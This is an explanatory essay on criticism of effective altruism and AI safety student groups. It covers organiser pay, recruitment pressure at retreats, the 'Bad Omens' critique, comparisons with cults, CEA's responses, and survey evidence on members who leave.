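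Kairos, which already supported AI safety groups, took over the workshops after the people running them moved to other jobs. It believes the workshops have a strong record of motivating talented people. It says a place costs about the same as one in its remote research programme and that the effects on participants are "within an order of magnitude" of each other, so a workshop's effect could be only a tenth as large. The workshops continued in 2026, when *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed one in Oxford for 19–22 June.

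BlueDot tried a different way of handling disagreement. Its *Context Week* describes four days in Berkeley in late summer 2026, when 24 participants read primary sources and debated assigned positions. Someone assigned to argue against a view has to find objections to it, and everyone else hears them without wondering whether the speaker is disloyal. This directly addresses the problem Dave had at his retreat, and a student group could hold such debates for free.

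### What pay does to organisers

Dave called his pay as an organiser "outrageous". He said it had not made him take the job more seriously, and he doubted that it led others to do much extra work. He believed most of them came from wealthy families. He wanted the funder to pay only students in need, or to cut the rate to something like $15 an hour.

Commenters also described a harm that Zabel had foreseen, which is that high pay attracts people who mainly want the money. A donor who had studied at Columbia pointed out that a student club, unlike a company, has no good way to remove them. Another participant replied that organisers had to apply to an outside funder and pass an interview, and that nobody advertised the jobs on campus, so a student who only wanted money would have to get involved in the club first.

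The other harm is harder to notice. An organiser who believes that promoting AI safety brings in more funding may start to emphasise it and gradually come to believe in it, because people dislike saying things they don't believe. This can happen without greed or dishonesty. If many former organisers go on to jobs in the movement, they take the bias with them.

One paid organiser reported the opposite of Dave's experience. They felt guilty about spending time on the club before getting the grant, and at least doubled that time afterwards. The funder's survey of organisers later supported this account.

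### "Bad Omens" and the people who stay away

The 2022 essay came from a student who should have been easy to recruit, having known about effective altruism for years and read some of 80,000 Hours' advice before university. The local group invited students to book a walk with a committee member, who would talk about effective altruism and give career advice. To the author this seemed too friendly, like the approach of a student religious group. Other students then confidently said that the group wanted to trick people into signing away their future income in exchange for belonging to a gang.

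The author stayed away, but later got to know some older members who argued well and never tried to convert anyone, and was gradually influenced by their ideas. The author thinks this would have happened much sooner without the encounter at university, so the group's counterfactual effect on this student was negative.

Other practices put people off. Some organisers introduced the movement by reading a prepared script, and some kept notes on private conversations in a database without asking. One organiser admitted that if they knew a sequence of moves that would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" use it. A friend of the author raised objections in the first week of an introductory fellowship. The organisers thanked him, gave no satisfying answer, and spent the following weeks building on the claims he had disputed.

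The essay's main point is that such methods lose students who look for holes in the arguments. Organisers aim for highly engaged members because they can count them, and students who want a purpose and accept the arguments readily become engaged fastest. The more critical students take longer, so a busy organiser spends less time on them. Yet the movement's leaders had recently ranked their greatest needs as government and policy experts, managers, people who can work out what matters most, founders, and people with social skills, all ahead of technical expertise in AI. The author thought people with several of these talents were the least likely to respond to a script.

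A series of recruitment stages can greatly reduce the share of sceptics even if no single stage looks very selective. If half of all newcomers are sceptics, and 40% of the sceptics and 50% of the others continue at each of four stages, the sceptics' share falls from 50% to 29%.

These percentages are invented, and the essay has no data. It illustrates its argument with two imaginary students, Alice the sceptic and Bob the believer. One commenter objected that one could just as easily imagine the group attracting an independent-minded student and an aimless one joining another club. The author admits that the problem is hard to detect, because people who leave an introductory talk rarely explain why. The essay recommends that organisers avoid anything that many people would find creepy if they knew about it, try new ideas out on friends outside the movement, and offer students who dropped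 out pizza in return for honest feedback.

### A test of undue pressure

All clubs want their members to agree with them, and a student who changes career after hearing a good argument has suffered no harm. Pressure becomes undue when the student can't see what is going on or can't easily refuse. An organiser or a parent could check this with four questions:

- Aims: does the student know, before accepting an invitation, what the organisers hope will come of it?
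- Urgency: could the student take a month to think and still get the same offer?
- Dependence: how much of the student's company or income comes through the group?
- Dissent: what does the student lose by disagreeing, or by leaving?

Effective altruism groups have a mixed record of being open about their aims. Critics accuse the introductory fellowship of hiding its purpose, but the Global Challenges Project names its subjects and mentions careers in its advertisements, and the retreat Dave attended was openly for longtermists. Taking notes on a student's private conversations without asking, however, is clearly not open. CEA also found fault with its own summit for organisers in May 2023. In *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?* (Pijpers, McCurdy and McKinnon, 2023), the team resolved to tell participants in future when it expected them mostly to help others rather than benefit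 themselves.

The urgency in these accounts came from the message that AI might soon kill everyone. Nobody reports a false deadline or a demand to commit on the spot. The speakers believed the message, but sincere alarm can rush a 19-year-old just as effectively as manufactured alarm. Dave went from newcomer to president within months, with little time to think between steps. An organiser could fix this by asking for no decisions at a retreat and getting in touch again a month later.

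Some people depend on the group more than others. Dave had found his friends there but did not need its money, whereas a student who pays rent with a stipend would find it harder to speak up. *Leaning into EA Disillusionment* describes an early infatuation in which people trust the community on points they haven't checked, and some change careers or leave old social and intellectual circles. McCurdy strongly recommends having another community to go back to, and remembers valuing one after some intense early retreats.

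The strongest evidence of undue pressure concerns the treatment of dissent. Dave gave his help to the fellows who agreed with him. Another former organiser, who had helped to restart a club at a different university, said that members who prioritised AI safety got more recognition, contacts and funding. This person was "quite certain" that they could get money from CEA by lying about their priorities, but refused to. This was the organiser's belief about CEA rather than something CEA did, but a student who believes that disagreeing means losing funding will be tempted to keep quiet.

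Leaving affected the two of them differently. Dave planned to keep spending time with Columbia's organisers, and someone had asked him to share his concerns. The other organiser was "basically fully estranged" from people whose company they had enjoyed. Neither reports threats or harassment. The accounts describe groups that rewarded agreement and sometimes handled people without their knowledge. That is bad in a club that claims to teach independent thought, but neither account describes a group that trapped anyone.

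### The comparison with cults

People often call effective altruism a cult, mainly those who have had little contact with it. Dave heard this before he joined. "Bad Omens" reports similar comments from mathematicians, one of whom had apparently never attended an event. A Cambridge organiser reported that at one freshers' fair, about ten groups of three were overheard calling effective altruism a cult after leaving its table. Some 2,000 to 3,000 people passed by, so this was 1–2% of them, though few of the others would have discussed it within earshot. In London, someone compared the group's free books to free Bibles. Boston's group lends its books instead, which saves money and looks less like missionary work.

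Judged by the four questions, the comparison to a cult is mostly wrong. A cult in the usual sense hides what membership involves, cuts people off from their families, takes control of their money and punishes those who leave. Effective altruism asks some members to pledge 10% of their income, but the money goes to charities the members choose. Its critics publish on its own forum, and the staff they criticise thank them there, while Dave kept his friends after he left.

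Certain methods make the resemblance closer. Warm attention to newcomers, a packed weekend away from home, and praise for adopting the group's beliefs can all weaken a person's judgement, regardless of who uses them or why. A student group that uses all three should expect the comparison, and explaining that its beliefs are true will not help much. The rumour itself also does damage, because sceptical students are likely to act on it before anyone from the group has spoken to them.

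### Replies and reforms

McCurdy thanked Dave, apologised for his experience at one of CEA's summits, and said the team shared his worry about reasoning. McCurdy said CEA most often turned down groups because their organisers agreed with the movement's ideas without understanding them. Interviewers checked for this by putting counterarguments to applicants. This is a sensible safeguard against applicants repeating ideas they don't understand, but it depends on interviewers recognising that someone can understand an argument and still reject it.

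McCurdy said that financial need was hard to verify, and that CEA had made its own smaller stipends optional instead of automatic. McCurdy had worked several part-time jobs as a student, and being paid had freed time for the group. CEA considered need-based grants that autumn. In October 2024, it reported that it had suspended guaranteed stipends for organisers of new groups because it thought the money could do more good elsewhere, a reason that does not imply that pay corrupts organisers.

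A member of CEA's online courses team said they would consider adding material on deference and groupthink to the curriculum, but guessed that much of the problem came from how people interacted rather than from the readings. Other commenters noted that CEA already advises facilitators to guide the conversation and not push their own opinions. Dave complained that enthusiastic new facilitators push their opinions anyway, so another guide seems unlikely to change much.

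MacAskill's main suggestion was to give AI safety its own movement, because he feared it would otherwise end up "eating" effective altruism. One reader worried that separate groups would have even less diverse opinions. CEA moved in MacAskill's direction when it tried supporting AI safety groups and then passed the work to Kairos, partly to concentrate on effective altruism's general principles, but these changes don't address the pressure at retreats.

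CEA continued to hold retreats, bringing 37 organisers together for three days in January 2024 and running another retreat that August for its pilot universities. *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes* (Uni Groups Team, 2024) announced that CEA would drop its usual winter retreat for organisers because other work fitted its plans better. The clearest change of mind concerned the 2022 post in favour of retreats, which its author withdrew about three weeks after Dave's critique appeared. The author now thought that retreats cost more than they had seemed to, that the critique had some merit, and that groups should concentrate on helping students learn and become excellent at useful things.

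In late 2024, during a discussion of CEA's plans for its pilot universities, a CEA staff member wrote that overzealous organisers had been a problem in the past but that "we are just pretty far from that world right now". That may be true, since the boom had ended and many groups were struggling to find organisers. But the plans also set targets for students taking significant actions, and "Bad Omens" attributes organisers' overzealousness to such targets.

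### How common it is

An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada said that none of this happened there. The group runs no introductory fellowship, pays nobody, and helps students with projects such as a cheap air purifier. The organiser suggested that "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" would have been a fairer title for Dave's post. Dave's information from outside Columbia came from conversations with organisers at selective American universities. In autumn 2023, only 22 of the roughly 80 groups in CEA's two mentoring programmes were in the United States.

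At least two commenters reported nearly identical experiences, one in a club and one at a retreat. The discussion is good evidence that Columbia was not unique, but it is almost useless for estimating how many groups are like Columbia's, as are the forum posts about the fellowship.

Surveys of people who left the movement would help, but the published ones mostly cover those who stayed. In Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results*, only 4.3% of respondents had stopped working on the movement's projects and 2.5% had stopped donating. When a reader asked about people who had left altogether, the researchers replied that such a survey had no feasible way to correct for their absence. In an older survey of members, 27% knew somebody who had disengaged. Of those members, 31% cited a lack of interest as a reason and 30% cited bad experiences with other people in the movement.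 These explanations are second-hand, and the bad experiences may not have involved pressure from organisers.

*More empirical data on 'value drift'* gathers several samples and concludes that highly engaged people drop out less often than earlier estimates suggested. It deliberately leaves open whether their reasons were good or bad. Low drop-out rates also don't show whether members feel pressured to stay, because satisfied members and those afraid to leave will both stay.

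A student group could find out more for about the price of the pizza that "Bad Omens" recommends. It could collect the names of everyone who came to a first meeting, with their permission, and have someone from outside the group ask those who stopped coming whether they had felt pushed. If ten out of fifty said yes, the true share among such students would probably lie between 11% and 33%. That range is wide, but an organiser could still conclude that the problem is not confined to one unhappy president.
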